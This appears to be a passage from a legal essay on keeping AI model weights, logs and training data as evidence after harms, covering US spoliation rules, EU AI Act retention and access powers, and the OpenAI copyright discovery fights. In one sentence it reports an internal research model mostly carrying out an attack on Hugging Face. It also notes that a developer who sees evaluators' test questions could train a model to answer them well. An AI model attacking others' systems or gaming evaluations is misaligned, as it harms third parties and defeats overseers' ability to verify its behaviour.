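The answer makes a large difference when a party has been careless. If the party loses a physical object, some federal courts can order an adverse inference for negligence. In *Silvestri* the appeals court upheld dismissal because the failure to preserve evidence had deprived General Motors of the only evidence from which it could build a proper defence. The court did not decide whether the failure was negligent or deliberate. For electronic information, the committee's notes rule out using a court's general powers to get round the requirement of intent. An injured person may therefore have a stronger remedy against a company that carelessly scraps a robot than against one that carelessly deletes the robot's weights.

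A plaintiff could argue that a model resembles a car more than a document, because investigators have to run it to find the fault. This argument makes some practical sense, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording of the rule. It would be stronger if the developer had also destroyed hardware, such as a device storing weights that nobody could copy.

### Whether the original is really lost

A developer that patches a model but keeps the old checkpoint has lost no evidence. Even if it deletes its main copy, another may survive in a backup or with a cloud provider or outside tester. The committee expected that copies of electronic information would often survive elsewhere, and it wrote in its notes that judges should take no further measures if the parties can restore or replace what was lost.

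Other evidence can sometimes replace the original. In *Barry*, the plaintiffs' experts worked out the truck's speed without the missing data. A developer might similarly argue that a full transcript of the fatal conversation makes the checkpoint unnecessary. But a claim of defective design or negligence may depend on how often the model gave similar answers and whether ordinary testing would have exposed the problem, and a transcript of one conversation would not show either.

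In principle, the developer could also train the model again from the same data. But random choices and rounding errors in training would probably produce different weights, and a judge might find the cost too high, because under the committee's notes the effort should be proportional to the importance of the evidence.

Losing a checkpoint does not prove that a party was careless. ACEDS's *Why Every Litigator Should Read Staggers v. Medtronic* reports that the court held that a company may have taken reasonable steps even though relevant data was lost. The rule doesn't require perfection, and judges consider the cost of preservation. That cost is low for weights, since a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which cost about $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Keeping every user's logs is much more expensive and raises privacy problems, so a developer has a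 better excuse for limiting how much of that data it keeps.

### What follows from carelessness

When a careless loss has caused prejudice, the judge can choose from a wide range of measures under (e)(1). Neither side automatically has the burden of proving prejudice. The committee thought it could be unfair to make a party prove the importance of information it has never seen, and someone suing over a deleted model would often be in that position.

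The National Law Review reports that the judge in *Barry* decided to tell the jury that the company had not preserved the data, and to let both sides present evidence and argument about it. The judge refused to tell the jury to hold the loss against the company. Under (e)(1) a judge can also exclude a particular piece of evidence if the missing material might have contradicted it. But judges can't use (e)(1) to impose measures that have the same effect as the sanctions in (e)(2), such as barring a party from offering any evidence for its only defence.

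### How a court finds intent

Under (e)(2) the judge can presume that the lost information was unfavourable, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, dismiss the case, or enter judgment against the party without a trial. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, based the adverse inference on what he called the common-sense observation that someone who knows evidence is relevant and destroys it probably had more to fear from it than someone who keeps it (quoted in Cozen O'Connor's *Spoliation of Evidence*). This reasoning doesn't apply to carelessness, because a person who loses a file by accident may have lost something helpful.

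The leading recent decision is *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025), from the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Richard Hoffer sued police officers over an arrest in which one of them used a taser on him twice. The taser was supposed to record a video each time, but the officer testified that the first video "had somehow been overwritten". Hoffer asked the trial judge to tell the jury that it could assume the video would have helped him. The judge refused, finding no good evidence that anyone had meant to keep the video from him, or even that it had existed.

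The appeals court upheld the refusal, holding that an adverse inference for lost electronic information requires intent to deprive. Negligence is not enough, and neither is acting knowingly. The party asking for the inference must prove intent by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, and the judge may decide whether it has done so without leaving this to the jury. The Second Circuit listed six other federal appeals courts that also require intent to deprive. For evidence that isn't electronic, it kept its older rule, under which negligence can be enough.

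The distinction between knowing deletion and intent to deprive will matter a great deal for models. An engineer who deletes a checkpoint to free up storage does so knowingly, but to prove intent to deprive, a plaintiff still has to show that the aim was to keep the checkpoint out of the case.

Direct proof of that aim is unusual, so judges look at the circumstances. The trucking company in *Barry* had departed from its normal practice, which looked suspicious, but the court accepted that it had wrongly believed the data was already gone. According to the law firm Sidley, the defendant in *Kosher Ski Tours* (2024) extended its litigation hold to some employees three days after their data had been deleted. The judge imposed sanctions but found no intent, because the defendant had credible explanations for the delay. In *Estate of Moreno*, by contrast, a technology chief testified that one purpose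 of the deletion policy was to get rid of "bad emails".

Automatic deletion can still lead to an adverse inference. Cimplifi's *Know When to Hold Em* describes a case in which a customer fell in an Outback Steakhouse and the restaurant's cameras, which ran on a seven-day loop, recorded over much of the footage. In 2024 a court allowed the jury to draw an adverse inference.

### Altering evidence in order to test it

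Sometimes a party can't examine evidence without changing it. Magistrate Judge Gesner (2006), in *Mirchandani v. Home Depot, U.S.A., Inc*, considered a ladder that had collapsed under a man. He and his co-plaintiff wanted to cut up one of its locking bolts to find out whether the metal was too soft. Gesner noted that they would have risked sanctions for spoliation if they had done this without asking the court, and set out four questions for deciding such requests:

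- Is the test reasonable, necessary and relevant to proving the case?
- Would it prejudice the other side, for example by limiting what that side can show at trial?
- Is there a less prejudicial way to get the same evidence?
- Are there adequate safeguards?

The court in *Mirchandani* allowed the destructive test. A photograph could not show what the bolt was made of, and the defendants had already inspected the ladder and filmed their own experiments with it. The plaintiffs had supplied a detailed protocol, and the defendants could attend. In *Bozick v. Conagra Foods, Inc. et al* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York called *Mirchandani* the leading case on destructive testing.

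The defendants had also wanted to show the jury someone climbing the ladder safely. Gesner observed that this would not disprove the claim, because the plaintiffs didn't say that the ladder would collapse every time. Similarly, if a chatbot's original fault was rare, showing it answer properly in court would not disprove the fault.

Investigators can usually avoid destructive testing of a model by working on a copy. They may still need the court's permission when only one specimen exists, such as a robot with weights locked inside its chip, or an agent whose stored memory changes whenever it runs. The four questions also help assess a developer who overwrote the only checkpoint and called it a necessary repair. The developer could have copied the files first and then made the same repair, so they would struggle to explain why the overwriting was necessary.

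### Why the law encourages repairs

Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence addresses a worry developers may have, that fixing a model after a death will look like an admission of fault. When someone takes a measure that would have made an earlier injury less likely, the other side can't use it to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The drafters did not want to discourage people from making things safer. A new system prompt, an output filter and corrective fine-tuning would all seem to qualify.

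A court can still admit evidence of the repair for other purposes, such as contradicting a witness or, if the developer disputes that a safer design was feasible, proving that it was. If an executive testified that nobody could have stopped the model from encouraging self-harm, the family could respond with evidence that the company's engineers did so in two days.

Rule 407 does not justify discarding the earlier version of a model. The jury can still hear what the model was like before the patch, and needs to in order to decide whether it was defective. The rule makes the earlier version more important, because the plaintiff can't use the patch to prove a fault and has to prove it from the unpatched model. The rule also doesn't stop a plaintiff from telling the judge about the patch in a motion over lost evidence, to explain what happened to the original.

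The California Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of the rule doesn't apply to strict liability claims, which a plaintiff can win without proving negligence. Plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases may therefore be able to use OpenAI's later fixes to support strict liability claims. This gives a developer in California more reason to hesitate before repairing a model, but it doesn't expand the developer's right to delete the original version.

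### One death, three outcomes

Suppose a man dies on a Monday after weeks of talking to a chatbot. On Tuesday his sister sends the developer the last transcript and writes that she is seeing a lawyer. On Wednesday the developer fine-tunes the model to stop it encouraging self-harm, and moves every user to the new version. If the sister later sues in federal court, the developer's duty to preserve evidence will date from Tuesday at the latest.

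**The developer archived the checkpoint.** Before the repair, an engineer copied the weights, system prompt and settings to locked storage. The developer has lost nothing, so Rule 37(e) doesn't apply. The sister's experts can ask to test the version her brother used. Under Rule 407, she can't use Wednesday's patch to prove that the old model was defective. If the engineer had saved the weights but overwritten the system prompt, the sister could still complain that the prompt was lost.

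**The developer lost the old checkpoint through carelessness.** Nobody told the storage team about the death, and a month later an automatic clean-up deleted the checkpoint. The developer knew a claim was likely and left the clean-up running, so a judge would probably find that it failed to take reasonable steps to keep the checkpoint. If no other copy turned up, the sister could argue that she was unable to show how often the old model behaved this way. She would not get an adverse inference, but the judge might let her tell the jury about the deletion. The judge might also stop the developer from using its own earlier test results as proof that the model was safe, since her experts could no longer check them.

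**The developer deleted the checkpoint on purpose.** On Thursday a manager told an engineer to remove it and its backups before the sister's lawyer could ask for them. The judge could instruct the jury to presume that the checkpoint would have hurt the developer's case, or even decide the case for the sister without a trial. She wouldn't have to prove prejudice separately. The judge could still choose a milder remedy if the transcript and other records already showed most of what happened, because the committee urges courts in its notes to fit the remedy to the wrong.

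The law would be less clear if the manager's plan failed because a forgotten backup survived. Ward and Smith's *Spoiler Alert* points out that Rule 37(e) doesn't appear to address failed attempts to destroy evidence. In *CAT3 v. Black Lineage* (2016), a magistrate judge imposed sanctions in a comparable situation. A party had apparently altered emails whose originals were recoverable, and the judge barred it from relying on its own versions and made it pay costs.

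Cases will often fall between carelessness and deliberate destruction. For example, a developer that says it deleted a dangerous model to prevent theft would have to explain to the judge why it didn't encrypt the files instead.

### When deletion is a crime

The manager might also face prosecution. Section 1519 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly alter, destroy or conceal a record, document or tangible object in order to obstruct a matter within the jurisdiction of a federal department or agency. This applies even before an investigation starts, as long as the person acted in contemplation of one. Section 1512(c)(1) makes it a crime to corruptly alter, destroy or conceal a record, document or other object, or to try to, in order to make it unavailable or unreliable in an official proceeding, such as a federal trial or a grand jury investigation. Each offence carries up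 to 20 years in prison.

The Supreme Court has narrowed both sections, but in ways that would do little to help this manager. *Yates v. United States* (2015) concerned a fishing captain accused of having his crew throw undersized grouper overboard to hide them from inspectors. The court voted five to four to overturn his conviction under section 1519. In the main opinion, four justices read "tangible object" as something people use to record or preserve information, which excludes a fish. A server storing checkpoints would meet that definition. A defendant could argue that weights are working machinery and so not a "record", but no court appears to have considered this.

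*Fischer v. United States* (2024) arose from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Prosecutors had relied on section 1512(c)(2), a broader ban on obstructing official proceedings. The Supreme Court limited that ban to impairing, or attempting to impair, the availability or integrity of records, documents, objects or other things used in the proceeding. Section 1512(c)(2) still covers deleting a checkpoint to keep it from a federal jury, and (c)(1) covers it regardless.

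The manager would have better defences in arguing that there was no intent to obstruct and no federal matter. Both sections mention altering evidence as well as destroying it, but an engineer who fine-tunes a model to protect users doesn't intend to obstruct anyone. Neither section itself covers a private lawsuit in a state court, such as the ChatGPT cases in San Francisco. Federal prosecutors would have to connect the deletion to a federal investigation or proceeding and prove intent beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the one in *Hoffer*.

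### English law

In England and Wales, the duty to preserve begins as soon as a party contemplates litigation, as Lewis Silkin's *The duty to preserve documents* (2026) explains. In the Business and Property Courts, parties must suspend relevant deletion, write to the employees concerned, and take reasonable steps to stop anyone holding documents for them from deleting those documents. A "document" is "anything in which information of any description is recorded", which probably includes model weights. Where a failure to preserve causes prejudice, judges have imposed costs, drawn adverse inferences, ordered forensic recovery and, in serious cases, thrown out a claim or defence. English judges have more freedom to impose sanctions than American judges, who are bound by the intent requirement in Rule 37(e)(2). Lewis Silkin knew of no English decision on preserving generative AI material, so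 English courts have yet to rule on altered weights.

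## What regulators can order kept and inspected

Courts can penalise a developer for losing an old model, but normally only after somebody has sued. Regulators can act sooner. Those in the European Union have especially wide powers over AI models, including demanding access to weights and, for some products, ordering a company to keep its data. But neither the EU's rules on AI incidents nor the new laws in California and New York automatically require a developer to keep the weights it has replaced.

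### Notice before altering a system

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, meaning the company that puts it on the market under its own name, to report serious incidents to a national regulator. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, score credit or rank emergency calls. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, within 10 days if somebody died, and within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

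Article 73(6) also requires the provider to investigate without delay. But the provider must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that involves "altering the AI system concerned" in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

Article 73(6) requires the provider to notify the regulator, but not to wait for a reply or make a copy of the system. Suppose a system ranks an emergency call too low and the caller dies. The provider could email the regulator, fine-tune the system an hour later and overwrite the old weights. The regulator might still object that this breached the provider's separate duty to cooperate.

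It is less clear whether the rule covers an urgent patch. The same paragraph makes corrective action part of the investigation, so the argument that a patch is a repair and not an "investigation" looks weak. A provider that patched the system before reporting the incident could argue more convincingly that the rule did not yet apply, because the paragraph sets out what happens after the report. A provider can avoid the dispute by mentioning the patch in an incomplete first report, which Article 73(5) allows.

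Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), providers would have to give notice of any change that could hamper the authorities' assessment. Its examples include updating the software or changing the configuration of the components involved, overwriting training datasets, disabling monitoring tools and modifying logs. A new system prompt would presumably count as a configuration change. The draft does not mention superseded weights. If an automatic clean-up deleted an old checkpoint a month after the patch, a regulator could argue that the provider had removed data needed for the investigation, but the provider would answer that it had not altered the system.

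The draft also covers deployers, the organisations that use a high-risk system. A deployer that can't reach the provider within 24 hours takes on the provider's duties, although it would rarely have the model's weights.

The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version of this guidance, which the Act required by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and invited comments until 7 November, according to its announcement, *AI Act* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, expected the final version to apply from August 2026.

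### When Article 73 starts to matter

In July 2026 the EU postponed its main rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, formally *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts and toys.

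The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers almost nothing yet, because Article 6, which defines a high-risk system, is in one of the postponed sections. The amended Article 111(2) also exempts high-risk systems already on the market before the new dates from everything in the Act except its ban on certain practices, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A recruitment system that goes on sale today is therefore outside Article 73 now, and may stay outside it for years.

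On the most natural reading, providers will first have to comply with Article 73 in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The law firms Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), describe the exemption for older systems in similar terms, but neither discusses Article 73(6). Providers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change the systems.

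The exemption could also give providers a reason to call a repair minor. After the new dates, a large enough repair to an older system might count as a significant design change and bring the whole system under the Act. An investigator would need the old version to check how large the repair was.

Even when fully in force, Article 73 will not cover many of the incidents that investigators care about. It applies to high-risk systems, and an ordinary chatbot is not usually one. Under Article 73, providers of AI in medical devices only have to report breaches of fundamental rights, because medical device law covers other incidents.

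### Orders to retain data

A power that European Union lawmakers added in the Omnibus will probably be more useful to investigators of the best-known AI products. The lawmakers gave the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, developed the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT is one example. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

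For these systems, the new Article 75a(6) lets the AI Office order a company to "retain all data and documents deemed to be necessary" for checking compliance with the Act. Weights are data, so an order could cover an old checkpoint along with its system prompt, filters and logs. The company could still repair its product, as long as it kept the earlier version.

However, the AI Office has to issue an order first, and it can do nothing about a checkpoint that the company deleted the week before. The duty to preserve evidence in US litigation is stronger because it starts without an order. The material must also be relevant to an obligation under the AI Act. If a chatbot encourages a user to harm himself, the AI Office might have to connect the case to the Act's ban on manipulative systems or on exploiting vulnerable people.

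AI Office inspectors can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy data on any medium, and seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. They can't use this power to enter a data centre in Texas, so they would have to order the company to provide access to weights stored there.

The AI Office can fine a company that ignores a retention order. If a company refuses an inspection, the AI Office can also charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Retention orders are not on the list of decisions that these daily payments can enforce, though that may not matter much, because the payments can't restore a deleted file.

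### Access to general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, the large models that developers adapt to many uses. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful ones to report serious incidents to the AI Office, but it has no equivalent of the rule on altering a system. Investigators would rely on Article 92, which allows the Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can do this when a company's documents are not enough to show whether it has complied, or to investigate EU-wide risks.

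Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also ask to inspect and modify the system's state during a conversation. This could be very useful for reproducing misbehaviour, since an investigator could restore the memory and context that were in place when it occurred. The developer has to meet the Commission's deadline and remove technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

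The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, the developer could see the test questions and train the model to answer them well. But if neither side has a log, the developer can later dispute what the evaluators did to the model and whether their results are genuine. The evaluators should therefore keep their own complete record.

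Nothing in the regulation's 15 articles requires a developer to keep a model version it has replaced. The Commission can demand access to whatever the developer still has, but the duty to remove technical limits would not help with a model that no longer exists. The regulation allows interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. To order them, the Commission must find an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. The list of possible measures is open-ended, so the Commission might try to order a developer to preserve weights. The developer could reply that the imminent loss of evidence does not itself endanger anybody.

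The time limits for fines make this gap more serious. The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step restarts this period, up to a normal maximum of ten years. A developer could face a fine in 2031 over a model it lawfully deleted in 2026, and both sides would have to rely on documents to argue about how the model behaved.

It is also uncertain which models the Commission can reach. The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market, according to the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a developer could argue that a model it uses only internally is outside the Act. OpenAI did tell the AI Office about the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which an internal research model had mostly carried out. Bastians and Herbosch argue in *The EU AI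 Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

So far the Commission seems to be relying mainly on written questions. In November 2026 it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of recent incidents, including how many there had been and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter that month urged EU leaders to carry out evaluations too, on the grounds that the strictest rules depend on companies' own declarations. If the companies had retrained their models in response to the incidents, evaluators would need the earlier checkpoints to verify the companies' answers.

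### Retention under the Code of Practice

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way for developers to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on incidents.

Signatories keep their records of a serious incident for at least five years from the incident or the date of the record, whichever is later. The records should cover the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the developer's response and an analysis of the root cause, including the relevant inputs and outputs. Signatories keep their main safety documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. It includes descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safety measures. They also keep earlier versions of the model's general documentation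 for ten years.

None of these rules mentions keeping weights. The Code's list consists of descriptions and analysis, which a developer can write without saving the model, though an investigator might argue that the weights are part of the information gathered about an incident. The Code's security section calls for developers to protect weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them, so its drafters evidently considered it normal for developers to delete models eventually.

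After ten years, an investigator could have an excellent account of how a model performed in the developer's tests but be unable to repeat any of those tests.

### The order to keep Grok's records

The Commission had issued a retention order covering an AI product before the AI Office gained its new powers. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were getting its chatbot Grok to undress people, including children, in photographs. On 8 January the Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok until the end of 2026. This extended a 2025 order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content.

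The order's legal basis was the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, not the AI Act. Article 72 of the DSA allows the Commission to require a very large platform to keep documents needed to assess its compliance. A spokesman said the Commission doubted X was complying and wanted the material to be available on request.

Within about a day, X limited image generation through Grok's account on the platform to paying subscribers. The following week it announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. X did not make clear whether it had retrained the model or only added filters. On 26 January the Commission opened a formal investigation.

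The order allowed these changes, and the Commission could not have justified keeping the feature running as evidence. The important question is whether X saved the version from early January. The Commission described the order as covering documents and data, which is broad enough to include weights and filter settings. But Article 72 refers only to documents, so X could dispute whether it had to keep a working copy of the model. Article 75a of the AI Act explicitly covers data, so a future order under it would leave less room for this argument.

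The EU's AI Act now also covers this kind of case. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. If a system has another purpose, its provider breaks the ban only when such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the safeguards are inadequate. To prove a breach, a regulator may need to reproduce the outcome on the system as it was before the repair.

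The retention order on Grok expires on 31 December 2026 unless the Commission extends it again. If it lapses while the investigation is still open, X could delete material the Commission has not yet requested, unless another duty requires X to keep it.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act mainly require developers of the most powerful models to publish safety plans and report incidents.

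| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual reporting deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Records to keep | Unredacted versions of published safety documents, for five years | Largely follows California |

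California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours, so outside those emergencies a developer there has less time to alter a model before the state knows about the incident. Neither law requires the developer to leave the model unchanged or keep a copy after reporting.

Many harms would not trigger a report under SB 53. The law covers, for example, loss of control over a model, if it results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, defined as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. One person's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot would probably not count. The law also covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights that result in death or injury, but retraining by the developer itself is authorised.

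New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the law in June 2025. It would have required developers to record their safety tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and to keep those records while the model was in use and for five years afterwards. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law closer to California's. Even the original bill would have required developers to keep only the instructions for the tests, not the model.

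### How aviation preserves the wreckage

AI law has no equivalent of the US aviation rule on preserving evidence after an accident. Under section 830.10 of Title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the aircraft's operator must preserve, as far as possible, the wreckage, the flight and voice recordings, and the maintenance records. This duty lasts until the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, takes custody of the material or releases it. The operator must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident until the Board says otherwise.

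Before the Board takes custody, the operator can move the wreckage only as far as necessary to free people, prevent further damage to the wreckage or protect the public. If possible, the operator must first sketch, photograph and take notes on its original position and condition.

Article 73(6) requires much less of an AI provider, which only has to tell the authorities before altering the system. An aircraft operator has to preserve the aircraft as soon as the accident happens, without waiting for an order. The difference is odd because a model is far easier to preserve than an aircraft, since a developer can copy it before making the repair.

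Storing a model and its logs creates theft and privacy risks that storing a wreck does not. A preservation rule for AI would therefore need to specify who can hold the material, how they must secure it and when they can delete it.

A duty to preserve AI models would also have to start earlier than the duty to preserve evidence after an air crash. A crash is usually obvious at once, but a family may discover a chatbot's part in a death only months later, after the developer has replaced the model several times. Developers would therefore have to archive each version when they deploy it, before anyone knows whether it will cause harm, just as airlines run recorders on every flight.

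## The fight over missing evidence in the OpenAI copyright cases

The copyright cases against OpenAI in New York have produced the fullest court record so far of disputed evidence at an AI company. The disputes concern chat logs, training datasets and a filter on ChatGPT's answers. Nobody has proved that OpenAI tampered with a model's weights to hide evidence, and the news publishers who want the court to punish the company don't allege that it did.

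The Authors Guild sued OpenAI in September 2023, and The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen similar cases went to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan in April 2025. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang handles the disputes over evidence. The main question is whether training a model on copyrighted works is fair use, which US law allows without permission. The publishers also want to know how often ChatGPT regurgitated their articles, or repeated them more or less word for word. OpenAI called this "a rare bug" in January 2024. The best evidence is in the output logs, OpenAI's stored records of conversations with ChatGPT.

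### The order to stop deleting logs

Less than a month after suing, the Times wrote to OpenAI about its duty to preserve ChatGPT's outputs. OpenAI continued to delete some of them, and in January 2025 the publishers asked the court to intervene. OpenAI called the request "extraordinary" and disproportionate, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pushes Back on NYT Request to Preserve User Output Data* (2025) reported. It also told the court it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work.

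On 13 May 2025 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to keep and store separately all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on, including chats that users chose to delete. In a letter asking her to reconsider, OpenAI argued that the order would make it disregard legal and contractual commitments to hundreds of millions of people, but added that it was "taking the steps it can to comply". The two sides agreed to end the order that autumn.

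The order could not restore logs that OpenAI had deleted in the 16 months between the Times's lawsuit and May 2025. For those logs, the publishers have to rely on the ordinary duty to preserve evidence.

### The 20 million conversations

The publishers first asked for a sample of 120 million conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. OpenAI proposed 20 million, and the publishers accepted that as a first step, but OpenAI then refused to hand over the whole sample. OpenAI (2025) pointed out that the publishers and their own expert expected only 0.001% to 0.006% of it, or 200 to 1,200 conversations, to contain relevant information. OpenAI didn't think it should have to expose millions of other people's chats to provide them. But ChatGPT has had many billions of conversations, and at the same rate, every ten billion would include between 100,000 and 600,000 relevant ones.

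In November 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million logs. When OpenAI asked her to reconsider, she noted that it had already paid to remove identifying details from the entire sample. She wrote that OpenAI had either changed its mind about producing the logs or never meant to produce them, and that neither would "bode well for OpenAI". OpenAI (2025) appealed to Judge Stein on grounds of privacy and proportionality, and he upheld her order on 5 January 2026.

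By then OpenAI had produced a version with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation. Judge Wang told the company at a hearing that the data were "unusable". A more readable version arrived on 22 January, a week before the period for gathering facts ended.

Some of the conversations in the sample were also substitutes. In the *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs’ Motion for Sanctions* (Lieberman, Maisel and colleagues, 2026), the publishers say OpenAI replaced about a million conversations because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 after a processing error. They put the total at over two million, or 10% of the sample, although the two groups add up to about 1.7 million, or less than 9%. If the missing conversations were typical, replacing them would hardly affect an estimate of how often ChatGPT regurgitated articles. The publishers argue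 that they weren't typical, and that the sample now contains too few conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web. The figures supporting this argument are redacted in the public version of their motion.

### Logs from before the filter

On 9 March 2026 Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, in datasets of 78 million and 10 million conversations. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that the logs dated from before OpenAI introduced a filter to block regurgitation. The datasets came from Project Giraffe, an internal OpenAI study of regurgitation. According to the publishers, OpenAI had collected the 78 million conversations by June 2023.

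A filter like this changes what users see without changing the weights. Someone who now asks ChatGPT for a newspaper article may get a refusal or a summary, even if the model could still recite the text. Testing the filtered product couldn't show the publishers what ChatGPT had told users before, which made the earlier records more important whatever OpenAI's motive. The filter looks much more like an honest repair than like destruction of evidence, because a copyright owner would normally want regurgitation to stop.

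In principle, an expert could instead run the old system without its filter. That would show what the model could regurgitate, but not how often it did so for real users. OpenAI has accused the Times of manipulating prompts to force ChatGPT to regurgitate text, and it could make the same complaint about an expert's tests. The logs avoid this problem because ordinary users wrote the prompts.

Neither of the two older log datasets includes conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles on the web. For those conversations, the publishers depend mainly on the 20 million sample, with its substitutions.

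OpenAI opposed producing the 78 million conversations, calling them unrepresentative and incomplete. In May 2026 it told the publishers that the dataset had been available since April 2025, on a machine it had set up for them to inspect training data. The publishers say OpenAI either hadn't realised the dataset was there or had buried it. In either case, the logs had been preserved but were no use to the publishers for a year.

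### The deleted books

The authors' main complaint is about Books1 and Books2, two training datasets that included books from Library Genesis, an online library of pirated works. OpenAI (2025) told the court that it had removed both in July 2022. It added that GPT-3.5 was the last model trained on such data and was no longer in ChatGPT by early 2023.

OpenAI first said it had deleted the datasets because of "non-use". *OpenAI Must Share Communications, Testify on Pirated Datasets* (Hershberger, 2025) reports that the company then withdrew that explanation and claimed that all its reasons were privileged as confidential legal communications. Judge Wang wrote, in a passage quoted by LegalReader, that OpenAI's position had "shifted several times". She also noted that, by OpenAI's own account, these were the only training datasets it had ever deleted.

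On 24 November 2025 she ordered OpenAI to hand over its internal communications about the reasons for the deletion. OpenAI filed an objection with Judge Stein, and the class plaintiffs responded in the *Class Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI’s Objection* (2025).

The reasons for the deletion matter because it happened about a year before the first of these lawsuits. To show spoliation, the authors would have to prove that OpenAI already expected litigation in July 2022. Messages about being sued would help them prove this, but OpenAI would benefit if the messages were about storage space. The privilege claim is awkward for OpenAI because it implies that lawyers were involved, though companies take legal advice about many risks without expecting a particular lawsuit.

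If the messages show that OpenAI knew it was infringing, a court could award damages of up to $150,000 per work, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Risks Billions as Court Weighs Privilege in Copyright Row*.

Deleting training data does not alter a model already trained on it. If OpenAI still has the relevant version of GPT-3.5, an expert could test whether it can reproduce passages from particular books. This would be a poor substitute for the datasets, because a model can't reproduce most of its training data, and a famous passage it does reproduce may have come from websites that quote it.

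### The sanctions motion

In January 2026, the publishers complained about OpenAI's log retention (Lidgett, 2026, *News Orgs. Want OpenAI Sanctioned In Copyright MDL*). Judge Wang postponed a decision on sanctions in March, and the publishers filed a much broader motion on 9 July. Their central allegation is that OpenAI told the court for two years that it couldn't readily search its training data or logs for their articles, when it had already done such searches.

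In September 2024, OpenAI told Judge Wang that it had no tools to search the training data efficiently. She ordered it to set up a secure room in San Francisco where the publishers' experts could search the data themselves. In May 2025, an OpenAI employee, Vincent Monaco, said under oath that the company had no way to search a large set of logs for specific content. The publishers say he contradicted this when he testified again in April 2026. Much of that testimony is secret, so outsiders can't judge how direct the contradiction was.

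Lieberman and colleagues also allege that OpenAI:

- destroyed nearly all logs from its API;
- destroyed billions of ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted or had chosen not to save;
- compressed tens of billions more, on at least 24 occasions after the Times sued, which made them unsearchable;
- kept deleting logs after the May 2025 order.

The complaint about compression is weaker than the one about deletion, because compressed logs are hard to use but not lost. OpenAI built its sample of 20 million conversations by retrieving and decompressing stored logs. The allegation about the order is more serious. The publishers say Monaco's testimony shows that OpenAI considered complying, decided it would be hard and took no steps, although the company had told the court it was doing what it could.

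They rely on four parts of Rule 37:

| Part | What it covers | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 37(b) | Disobeying a court order | Deleting logs after May 2025 and over-redacting the sample |
| 37(c) | Failing to disclose or update information | Withholding Project Giraffe's datasets and tests |
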